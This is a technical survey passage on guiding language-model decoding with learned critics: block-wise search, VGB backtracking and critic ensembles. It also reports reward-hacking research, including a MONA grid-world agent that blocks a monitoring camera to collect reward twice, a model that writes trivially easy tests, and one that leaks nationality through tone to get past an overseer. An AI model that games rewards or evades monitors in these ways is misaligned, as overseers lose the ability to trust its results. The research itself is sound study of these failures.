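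Consistent bias in the critic matters more when blocks are short. If the critic adds 0.03 to the score of any block with a confident tone, the bonus seldom matters when the true difference between blocks is 0.2, but it outweighs a difference of 0.0125. With short blocks, the bias also pushes hundreds of choices in the same direction. Frequent selection moves the text further from what the base model would write, and an early mistake affects everything after it unless the decoder can backtrack.

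How far ahead a planner searches and how many steps it executes before replanning are separate settings. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners that optimise a long plan but execute only the beginning before replanning. Scoring the plan at its final step could make a usable model look bad, because the planner never executed that step. Scoring it at the point of replanning fixed the problem on two tasks. They recommend that researchers report both the replanning interval and the point at which they score. A text decoder could similarly generate 500 tokens to judge a candidate and keep only the first 100.

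### Block-wise search in long mathematical reasoning

Wang and colleagues tested block length directly in their work on value-guided search. Their base models were small DeepSeek reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before answering. A response typically contains hundreds of line breaks, often in the middle of a thought, so searching line by line would mean consulting the critic hundreds of times with no natural boundary between steps.

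Wang and colleagues trained the critic using about 45,000 mathematics problems. Four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, together generated 14 solutions to each problem. They cut every solution at four random points and had the 1.5-billion-parameter model complete it from each point. They labelled each completion correct, incorrect or unfinished, and removed the problems on which all 56 completions failed. This left 2.5 million examples. The critic, also with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the label from every position in the completion. Its value for a partial solution is the probability it assigns to "correct".

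The decoder uses beam search as described earlier, with blocks in place of steps. For a budget of N, it keeps N/2 partial solutions and draws two new blocks for each (a beam width of 2). When the solutions are finished, it takes a weighted vote, adding up the critic's scores for all solutions that agree and choosing the answer with the highest total. For large budgets, Wang and colleagues split the search into independent parts, as Hugging Face did. The search generates about as much text as N independent responses, so comparisons at the same N are fair. The critic adds well under 1% to the computation because the decoder consults it only once per block.

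They compared blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets they tried, and accuracy fell with shorter blocks. The average response was 11,219 tokens long, so the best setting used about three blocks per response, compared with about 700 at the shortest block length. The longest response the models could write was 16,384 tokens, so with blocks of that length the critic scored only finished solutions. Consulting the critic a few times during writing therefore worked better than consulting it very often or only at the end. The test had only 30 problems, and the same examination counts towards the averages below, so the best block size is less certain than the drop in accuracy with very short blocks.

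Wang and colleagues suggest that consulting an imperfect critic at every token may cause cascading errors. They also note that Mudgal and colleagues gained more from extra computation when the critic guided generation block by block than when it did so token by token. The block-length results fit this explanation, but frequent selection also reduces variety, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

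Another test used randomly chosen intermediate blocks and kept everything else the same, including the final weighted vote. Accuracy fell at every budget, so the critic's scores for unfinished text carried useful information.

The final vote mattered as much as the search. When the decoder returned the solution with the highest score instead, searching brought no gain over best-of-n. A single error is less likely to change the result of a vote. If three solutions with scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 agree on an answer, their total of 1.5 beats a lone solution with a score of 0.95, which would win if the decoder picked the top score. The table shows accuracy in percent on two years of AIME and of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

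| Base model and budget | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, N = 256 | Plain vote | 71.0 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 39.7 |
| 1.5B, N = 256 | Weighted vote, no search | 69.6 | 45.1 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| 1.5B, N = 256 | Search and weighted vote | 72.0 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 45.7 |
| 7B, N = 128 | Plain vote | 77.1 | 56.5 | 34.7 | 33.8 | 50.5 |
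| 7B, N = 128 | Search and weighted vote | 82.2 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
| 14B, N = 64 | Plain vote | 80.6 | 67.0 | 40.6 | 50.1 | 59.6 |
| 14B, N = 64 | Search and weighted vote | 86.7 | 59.6 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 61.0 |

For the smallest model, the full method beat plain voting by 6.0 points on average, with 3.5 points from weighting the votes and 2.5 from the search. The standard deviations were 1.0 for the search and 1.4 for the weighted vote, so the gain from searching is modest compared with the noise. Searching with two existing process reward models instead of the new critic added only 0.4 points to a weighted vote. At least one of 256 independent responses was correct for 63.9% of the problems, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

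The advantage over plain voting shrank to 1.4 points with the 14-billion-parameter model, and on AIME 2025 plain voting scored 7.4 points higher, or about two problems out of 30. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differed from what the critic was trained on. The critic was also trained to predict whether the smallest model would succeed, which is the wrong target for a larger model that can finish solutions the smallest cannot. Neither explanation accounts for the 6.1-point gain on AIME 2024 with the same model and critic. Still, a developer who changes the base model should rerun the comparison with plain voting before relying on an old critic.

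### Short horizons in training

A short horizon can also limit what a system learns to do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method of this kind, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards it only for

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer can see the point of.

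MONA targets reward hacks that need several steps, where an early action has value only because it sets up a later one. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for being thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which earned high rewards for code that did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the rewards were lower but the code was better. The reward for passing the tests was not credited to the earlier step of writing them, so the model gained nothing by making them easy.

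Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon in a small grid world. An agent has to push one box into a hole while a camera monitors it, but it can block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The longer the horizon, the more likely the agent was to learn this trick. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

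MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still write code that detects the expected tests and returns the stored answers. The method also performs worse when the overseer wouldn't recognise the best strategy. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert Go players but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

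The protection also depends on how the overseer determines approval. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, even though knowing it would have helped the later decision. When they based approval on scoring the result after a frozen copy of the model completed the task, hacking returned because the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, rules out highly accurate outcome simulators for the same reason.

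Most text critics learn from outcomes in much this way, so they would make poor sources of approval. For the same reason, a decoder with short blocks isn't short-sighted in MONA's sense. It commits to only a little text at a time, but the critic's score already includes the reward expected at the end.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned approval in the grid world. In Farquhar and colleagues' released results, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with exact approval never did. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. It had trained for just 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so it may have avoided hacking only because it had not yet learned much.

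## Correcting compounded critic errors by backtracking

A guided decoder may call its critic hundreds of times per response, so small errors in the scores can add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues worked out how these errors accumulate under the product rule, which multiplies the base model's probabilities by the critic's values. They also designed a decoder that limits this accumulation by sometimes deleting text it has already generated.

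### How small errors grow with length

Their first example uses the toy language described earlier, in which the letters a, b and c are equally likely and a string fails if it contains a c. For a string of H letters, a prefix of h letters without a c has a true value of (2/3)^(H−h), whether it ends in a or b. With exact values, the decoder therefore writes a and b equally often. Now suppose that the critic overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. The decoder then writes a with probability

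(1 + ε)/(2 + ε)

instead of 1/2. For ε = 0.1 that is 0.524. In a string of 100 letters, the expected number of a's rises from 50 to 52.4, a shift of about half a standard deviation. In 1,000 letters it rises from 500 to 524, or 1.5 standard deviations, because the shift grows in proportion to the length while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. With ε = 1, the decoder writes a two-thirds of the time, and any given 100-letter string with equal numbers of a's and b's turns up at less than 0.3% of its proper rate.

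None of this lowers the reward. The critic still gives 0 to any prefix containing a c, so every string the decoder writes satisfies the constraint. The error only skews which valid strings appear, which matters to someone who wants varied test cases but not to someone who needs one valid string.

The decoder also loses reward in their second example. The strings consist of 0s and 1s, which the base model writes equally often, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target distribution makes a string about 2.7 times as likely for every 1 it contains, so 73% of the letters should be 1s. The critic lags one letter behind, so it gives each prefix the true value of the prefix one letter shorter. Its scores are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86. But the two candidates for the next letter extend the same prefix, so they receive the same score and the critic doesn't help choose between them.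 The average reward is therefore 0.5 instead of 0.73. One letter later, the critic's score shows whether the previous letter was a good choice, but a decoder that only moves forward can no longer change it.

### Why consistent critics avoid the problem

These errors compound because the critic's scores are inconsistent with one another. The true value of a prefix equals the average true value of its one-token continuations, weighted by the base model's probabilities. In the first example with ε = 0.1, the critic scores a prefix ending in *a* at 1.10 times its true value, while its scores for the continuations average 1.05 times that value.

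A critic that always satisfies this averaging rule is the exact value function for some reward, namely the one given by its own scores for finished texts. The guided probability of each token is then the base probability multiplied by

V(text with the token) / V(text without it)

When we multiply these ratios over a whole text, each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels, leaving only the scores of the finished text and the empty text. If a consistent critic is always within 10% of the true value, no text's probability is wrong by more than a factor of 1.21, however long the text. A consistent critic would need much larger errors to produce the bias in the first example. To make the decoder write a with probability 0.524 at each of 100 positions, it would have to score a string of 100 a's about 14,000 times as high as a string of 100 b's.

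Ordinary training on outcomes does not enforce the averaging rule. One way to guarantee it is to train a second language model and define the critic by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues call this an implicit value function, and guidance with it amounts to sampling from the second model. They cite earlier experiments in which implicit critics were better at guiding individual choices, though such critics may be harder to learn. For an ordinary critic, a developer can measure the inconsistency without labels by comparing the score of a partial text with the average score of its sampled continuations. Even a consistent critic can be wrong, because it may be consistent with the wrong reward.

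### The VGB algorithm

VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, works with an ordinary, inconsistent critic. It treats all possible texts as a tree. The empty text is the root, the children of each text are its one-token continuations, and the finished texts are the leaves. Starting from the root, the decoder repeats four steps:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current text for this round.
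2. Otherwise, give each child a weight equal to the base model's probability for the new token times the critic's value for the child.
3. Give the parent, which is the current text without its last token, a weight equal to the critic's value for the *current* text.
4. Move to one of the children or to the parent, with probability proportional to the weights.

For finished texts, the algorithm uses the true reward, when available, instead of the critic's value. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the current text if it is finished and otherwise starts again. The walk stays put half the time so that it doesn't alternate forever between texts of odd and even length.

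In the three-token example from the first section, the children's weights are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, which sum to 0.36. The exact value of the current text is also 0.36, so the walk is as likely to go back as forward. If the critic had overrated the current text at 0.72, two out of three moves would go back. With the lagging critic, 65% of moves after a 0 go back, compared with 41% after a 1, so the score that came too late for the product rule helps the walk remove bad letters.

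The finished texts come out in the right proportions even if the intermediate values are wrong. If the critic overrates an unfinished text by a factor of two, the weight for entering it from its parent doubles, but so does the weight for going back. Each link in the tree therefore has the same weight in both directions, equal to the base model's probability of the longer text times the critic's value for it. In the long run, the walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished text has only one link, whose weight is the base probability times the true reward, as the target distribution requires. Errors in the intermediate values change how long the walk spends among unfinished texts, but not the relative frequencies of finished ones.

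Rohatgi and colleagues adapted the method from a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989. The walk draws random solutions to a constraint problem using only rough counts of the solutions that remain after each choice. The adapted method uses a value function in place of those counts.

### The guarantee and its cost

Their main theorem assumes that the critic is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value for every partial text, and that the reward for finished texts is exact. After about

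H² (1 + ε)⁴ ln(1/δ)

rounds, leaving out constants and smaller factors, the finished texts follow the target distribution to within a total error of δ. More rounds can make δ as small as desired even though the critic stays as inaccurate as before.

The number of moves grows quadratically because, with an exact critic, the walk goes back as often as forward. Such a walk needs about H² moves to get H steps from its start, so 1,000 tokens take about a million moves instead of 1,000. The walk may also end on an unfinished text, and the restarts raise the total to roughly H³, although making the walk stay longer at finished texts brings this back to about H². A critic that can be wrong by a factor of two raises the bound 16-fold. Using blocks instead of tokens reduces H, but the decoder then has to sample from too many possible actions to list. This multiplies the computation by the largest ratio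 between the target's and the base model's probability for any single block. Backtracking still takes far less computation than drawing complete strings and discarding the failures. In the three-letter language, only about one in 4 × 10¹⁷ strings of 100 letters passes.

The condition on the critic is hard to meet because a dead end has a true value of 0, so any positive score for it is wrong by an infinite factor. Search also tends to exploit these overrated dead ends. If the final reward is exact, the walk never finishes on a failed text, but it can waste a long time in a branch that has no successful completions.

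A second theorem requires only that the ratio of the critic's value to the true value, and its inverse, each be close to 1 on average over texts drawn from the target distribution. The bound on the number of rounds then grows with H⁵, and the guarantee is weaker. Most texts drawn from the target keep at least a fraction of their probability under the target, and this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/H.

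Ordinary training does not guarantee even this, since a small squared error is not enough. Suppose that only one string of 40 bits is correct, and that the critic gives 0 to every prefix of up to 20 bits and exact values after that. Its error is never more than one in a million, yet any search has to guess about 20 bits without help, which takes about a million tries. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the critic's error is always below a known multiple of the base model's success rate on the prompt, adding that amount to every score satisfies the second theorem's condition.

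Backtracking corrects misjudgements of unfinished text, but not errors in the final reward, which is often learned as well. If the learned reward can be wrong by a factor of k, the walk converges on the base probability times that reward, and no finished text's probability is wrong by more than a factor of k². For k = 1.2 that is 1.44 at any length, so errors still do not compound, but more rounds do not reduce this error. The bound also gives little protection against exploitation. If a bad answer deserves a score of 0.01 and the reward model gives it 0.9, k is 90 and the bound allows probabilities to be wrong by a factor of up to 8,100.

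### Experiments on brackets and code

In the experiments, VGB returned the first finished text it reached. This saves time, but the theorem does not cover stopping early, which can bias the distribution.

The most detailed test used strings of 32 balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings in which square brackets were four times as common as round ones, then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets to complete. The critic learned from 10,000 completions of this opening, and no method had access to the true reward. The table shows results from 3,000 completions per method. A step is one generated token or one move of the walk.

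| Method | Steps per completion | Correct | Different correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Product rule | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Best of 32 candidates for each 8-token block | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Picking the highest-scoring token was the most accurate method but produced only 18 different answers. VGB was nearly as accurate and kept its answers varied. On one opening, the product rule most often made its first mistake at token 4, 5, 6 or 8. The critic's scores then fell quickly, which could prompt the walk to backtrack well before the end.

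Whether this is worth 393 steps depends on the purpose. With a checker, repeating the product rule until it succeeds would take fewer than two attempts on average, or about 30 steps. Without a checker, the same 393 steps would be enough for 23 completions by the product rule, and the critic could choose the best one. The experiment did not test this alternative.

A further test on 12 openings gave every method the true reward at the end and measured how closely the positions of the opening brackets matched the target distribution. VGB was closer than the product rule on all 12, with an average error of 0.25 against 0.39. At this length, VGB took an average of 416 steps, modestly fewer than the 604 needed to draw base-model completions until one was correct. That slower method matches the target exactly. Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, so VGB with momentum took far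 fewer steps, but its distribution was no better than the product rule's.

The second language-model test used Qwen-2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a simple Python function, with at most 32 new tokens each. A checker supplied the final reward, so VGB and the product rule both returned only valid test cases. Rohatgi and colleagues compared 1,000 from each method with the target distribution. The error in list lengths was 69.8 (standard error 8.0) for VGB and 92.2 (standard error 6.6) for the product rule. The two methods were about equal on the types of object in the lists and on the share of distinct test cases (37.4% and 37.0%). VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the critic received only the base model's internal representation of the last token, instead of the usual average over all the generated tokens.

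A synthetic task showed that a lagging critic can arise naturally in training. The task used strings of bits in groups of four or five, where the last bit of each group records whether the earlier bits contain an odd number of 1s. A string succeeds only if all these last bits are 0. Neural networks quickly learn to read the last bit but take longer to learn to predict it from the earlier bits, so for much of training the critic detected a bad group one bit too late. During this period, VGB found successful strings faster than the product rule, and its lead grew with string length.

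Backtracking can help even without a trained critic. In one test, Qwen had to write a sentence without the letter "e", and it succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. Blocking every token that contains an "e" can leave the model with no good next token, and one sentence produced this way included the misspelling "hamburgars". VGB used a simple rule that gave 0 to any text with an "e" and otherwise a score that rose as the text neared its full length. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent across a wide range of settings.

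### Parallel and any-order versions

VGB is hard to speed up with parallel hardware because each move depends on the last. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves an essentially equivalent guarantee for particle filtering, the randomised search described earlier. The number of partial texts that particle filtering extends has to grow with H, so the total work is still about H². But it can extend them all in parallel, so it needs only about H consecutive rounds, compared with roughly H² for VGB.

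Their experiments also suggest that matching the target distribution is the wrong goal for some tasks. On most problems in Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, particle filtering with 32 partial solutions was at least as accurate as best-of-32. In theory, a more accurate critic should improve particle filtering further. On ten of the problems, however, sharpening a process reward model's scores often increased both the measured error and the share of correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharper scores eliminate more wrong solutions but also miss some kinds of correct ones. This matters little when one correct answer is enough.

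VGB can delete only the last token, so correcting an early mistake means undoing everything written since. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for masked diffusion models, which fill in the blanks of a text in any order. This version can blank out any token and favours removals that raise the critic's value for what remains. In theory it still takes about H² steps. When repairing faulty bracket strings, it reached nearly perfect accuracy with far fewer moves than VGB. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) generalises VGB in a different way, showing that it is a special case of a random process with rewinding.

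### Backtracking compared with replanning

Model predictive control replans from the robot's actual state after every action, so an error in the last prediction does not carry over into the next plan. But the robot cannot undo an action. If it knocks a glass off a table and the glass breaks, every later plan has to start with the glass broken.

An ordinary guided decoder also queries its critic again at every token, but this doesn't help if one wrong bracket has already made every completion invalid. VGB can delete the bracket. However, its only feedback is the critic's scores for other texts and the reward at the end, with no observations from outside. A mistake that affects neither the scores nor the final reward therefore stays in the text.

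Mathematical reasoning lies between the two cases, because a model can write that its last step was wrong and continue from there. The mistake stays in the text but doesn't rule out a correct answer, so deletion probably helps less here than it does with brackets. Deletion also works only if the deleted text hasn't affected anything else. Deleting the tokens that sent an email doesn't unsend it, so an agent's decoder can safely backtrack only as far as the agent's last irreversible action.

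## Combining several critics

When VGB backtracks, it checks a critic's score only against the same critic's scores for other texts. A decoder with several critics can also check them against each other, because an error in one critic may be absent from the rest.

### Why separately trained critics disagree

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task. Its members usually learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They are trained to match the same labels, so they agree on inputs that resemble the data. The labels don't constrain their predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so each network extrapolates in its own way. Disagreement is therefore a rough sign that an input is unlike most of the training data, and a search tends to find overrated candidates among these unfamiliar inputs.

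In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found this pattern among 25 reward models of the same size. On ordinary pairs of summaries, the largest models' accuracy averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. As reinforcement learning moved a language model's summaries away from the training data, the reward models' rankings of them agreed less and less.

A planner can combine an ensemble's scores into a single score in several ways. For example, two unfinished solutions, A and B, might have true chances of success of 0.6 and 0.3. Four critics might score A at 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, and B at 0.95, 0.90, 0.35 and 0.30.

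| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.600 | 0.625 | B |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.30 | A |
| Minimum of a random pair | 0.55 or 0.60 | 0.30, 0.35 or 0.90 | A five times in six |
| Average minus half the variance | 0.599 | 0.580 | A |

Averaging the scores favors the worse solution because two critics overrate it badly. The minimum score won't be too high as long as at least one critic doesn't overrate the candidate, but it tends to be too low. The lowest of ten independent, unbiased estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, and the highest is too high by the same amount. The lower of two randomly chosen estimates is on average only 0.56 standard deviations too low.

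Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its training loss. If one member of the ensemble scores every response to a prompt five points lower than the others do, the minimum is always that member's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Critics that output a probability of success already share a scale.

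### Ensembles in control

Control researchers first used ensembles widely for dynamics models. Two well-known examples from 2018 are ME-TRPO (Kurutach and colleagues), which trains a policy with an ensemble of models, and PETS (Chua and colleagues), which plans with an ensemble. PETS averages a plan's predicted reward over the ensemble, so a plan that works only in one faulty model loses most of its advantage.

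Lutter and colleagues tested the same kind of averaging in their comparison of dynamics models. With models that predict a single next state, an ensemble doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% in the others. Models that predict a probability distribution, as in PETS, gained more. Using more than five members helped little, although computation grew in proportion to the number of members.

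Yet the exploits described earlier, in which the ball passed through the cup and the humanoid floated in midair, occurred with ensembles of five models. Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles are not enough to prevent exploitation. Averaging protects only weakly against a large error by one model. If one model in five predicts a reward of 1 for an impossible plan and the rest predict 0, the plan averages 0.2 and scores higher than a feasible plan worth 0.1.

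TD3 (Fujimoto and colleagues, 2018) instead combines critics, and takes the lower of two estimates. Both critics learn from the target

r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

which offsets some of the upward bias that builds up when a critic learns from its own estimates. This became standard practice, and MR.Q uses it too. TD-MPC2 trains five critics and takes the minimum of a random pair in its training targets, but it scores plans with an average. Its planner, where the search for high scores happens, therefore has the weaker protection.

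### The minimum over ten critics

Chang and colleagues traced the failure of search to overestimation, then extended TD3's rule to ten critics. Their algorithm, MRS.Q, uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in the training targets and as the value of the last predicted state when the planner scores a plan. The table shows average scores after a million training steps, including those on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid with or without hands.

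| Method | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q without search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q (search, minimum of ten) | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On Gym, taking the minimum mostly reversed the drop in performance caused by search. The 95% interval for MRS.Q, 1.46 to 1.60, overlaps that for MR.Q without search, 1.41 to 1.52. On the Control Suite, search with ten critics remained slightly worse than no search. The clearest gain was on the humanoid with hands, although that comparison is slightly confounded because MRS.Q chose a new motor command at every step and MR.Q at every second step.

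Chang and colleagues then changed one part of MRS.Q at a time. The next table gives the resulting change in average score.

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 critics | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| 5 critics | −0.37 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| 20 critics | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of a random pair from the 10 | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
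| Average of the 10 when scoring plans | −0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

If the effects are additive, going from two critics to ten accounts for 0.63 of MRS.Q's 0.87 gain over MR.Q with search on Gym. The rest would come from smaller changes, such as removing the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions. The number of critics hardly mattered on the Control Suite. Chang and colleagues suggest that the suite's frequent, smooth rewards and fixed-length episodes leave less overestimation to correct. Taking the minimum over ten critics also helped TD-MPC2 less, improving it by 0.02 to 0.11, and on Gym the gain was within the noise.

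The last row of the table is the most relevant to text. Critics such as FUDGE's learn from finished texts rather than from targets they generate themselves, so a decoder can take the minimum over several critics only when it scores candidates. In the control experiment, taking the minimum at that step improved results on Gym by 0.33, though some of the gain may reflect better training data, since the planner also collected the data.

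If a text critic learns from its own estimates, using the minimum of several critics' estimates in its training targets could overcorrect for overestimation and make the values too low. With independent errors of 0.001, the lowest of ten estimates is on average 0.0015 too low. Without discounting, this error could accumulate to 1.5 over 1,000 tokens, which is more than the whole range of a success probability.

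### Ensembles of reward models

The first tests on language models used reward models that score finished responses. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with ensembles of five reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and the proxies in the main experiment had 44 million parameters each. The five proxies shared training data and differed only in the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the examples. In half of the experiments, a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between human judges.

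In Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the base model wrote up to 12,500 responses per prompt. When they scored each response by the minimum of the reward models' scores, or by the average minus half the variance, the true reward never fell as the number of responses grew. The final true reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain average also prevented a decline with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. Adding a fifth reward model to an ensemble of four helped little. When they trained the language model with PPO instead, ensembles reduced the decline in true reward but stopped it only in combination with a small penalty on KL divergence.

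Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from human judges. They compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. In one, the members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in fine-tuning. In the other, each member was pretrained separately, with different starting weights and a different sample of text. For the largest members they tested, the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected response to an ordinary one.

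| Scorer | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Shared pretraining, average | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Separate pretraining, average | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Pretraining the critics separately mattered more than the choice of combining rule for summaries, but less for assistant replies. Taking the minimum score did worse than averaging in all four comparisons, and slightly better only for summaries scored by smaller models.

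### Why shared errors survive the minimum

Critics fine-tuned from the same pretrained network start with the same representation of text, so they share many of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by having one reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and other reward models score its pick. An ordinary summary scored 0.67 on average. The pick scored 2.88 from the model that chose it, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining, and 2.35 from models with different pretraining. Comparison with the differently pretrained models therefore showed an overestimate of 0.53, while comparison with models that shared its pretraining showed only 0.25. The full overestimate may be larger, since all the models learned from the same preference data.

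In the earlier example, two of the four critics gave solution B low scores. The result changes if all four have learned to associate a confident tone with right answers, and B is wrong but sounds confident. They now score B at 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. The minimum is 0.85, far above B's true value of 0.3, and the variance is as small as A's, so every rule in the table picks B.

The same thing happens on average over many candidates. In the next table, a search picks the highest-scoring of 16 candidates, and each critic's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The candidates are all equally good in the middle column. In the last column, their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a perfect scorer would reach 1.8 on average.

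| Scorer | Winner's overestimate, equal candidates | Winner's true value, varying candidates |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Four critics, independent errors, average | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Four critics, independent errors, minimum | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Four critics, errors correlated at 0.75, average | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Four critics, errors correlated at 0.75, minimum | 1.1 | 1.3 |

When the critics' errors are independent, taking the minimum of their scores almost removes the overestimate, but taking the average picks slightly better candidates because it is less noisy. This may be why the average did better in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. The minimum works better when a few critics make very large errors, as in the first example. When the errors are correlated, neither rule picks much better candidates than a single critic does, and the minimum is still 1.1 too high.

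Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the loss as an effective number of critics. If J critics have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent critics. At ρ = 0.75, four critics count as 1.2, and no number of them can count as more than 1.33. In a test with language-model judges and reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. The true figure may be higher, because the errors were measured against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

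They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from an ensemble's scores alone. If all the critics give a response two extra points, the response may be two points better or every critic may be wrong by two, and the scores are the same either way. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a checker or human judgement.

Some shared errors are easy to recognise once a language model has learned to exploit them. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did not eliminate any of them. About 8% of the assistant replies in the training data were lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the model's replies were. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, while summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. A decoder that only selects among a base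 model's proposals would probably shift in the same direction, but less far. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, a 2025 paper on limiting optimisation to familiar responses, still warns that all members of an ensemble may make the same errors on responses unlike the training data.

More recently, Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. The 32 answers included a correct one for 37% of the problems. With the judges' average score, they selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% with the minimum score and 7.5% with the best single judge. None of the six rules they tried for combining the judges was distinguishable from the plain average. Combining the five judges beat using a single judge by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of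 0.3 to 5.8. The base model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so differences between the rules would have been hard to detect.

### What several critics cost

Separate models use the most memory and computation, since five critics need five times as much of both as one. They are also the only option that allows the critics to have different pretraining.

Critics that share one network and differ only in their low-rank adapters need much less memory than separate networks. An adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the original. But each adapter changes the network's internal calculations, so each critic still needs its own pass through the network.

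Last-layer heads save computation as well. The network processes the text once, and each head, with about 4,096 weights in this example, turns the resulting representation into a score. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes this as a common way to reduce the computation an ensemble needs. The heads can differ only in how they use the representation, so none of them can use information it leaves out. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier work found ensembles of adapters more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one also saves computation, but the merged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to measure.

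Chang and colleagues' ten critics also share an encoder, but each is a four-layer network with about 0.8 million weights, so they can differ more from one another than linear heads can. They keep training on new experience as the planner collects it.

In text generation, the extra computation from using several critics depends on how often the decoder calls them. In the block-wise search of Wang and colleagues, one critic took well under 1% of the computation, so ten separate critics of that size would add less than 10%. A decoder that scores many candidates for every token would have a much stronger reason to use heads instead of separate critics.

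### Ensembles for unfinished text

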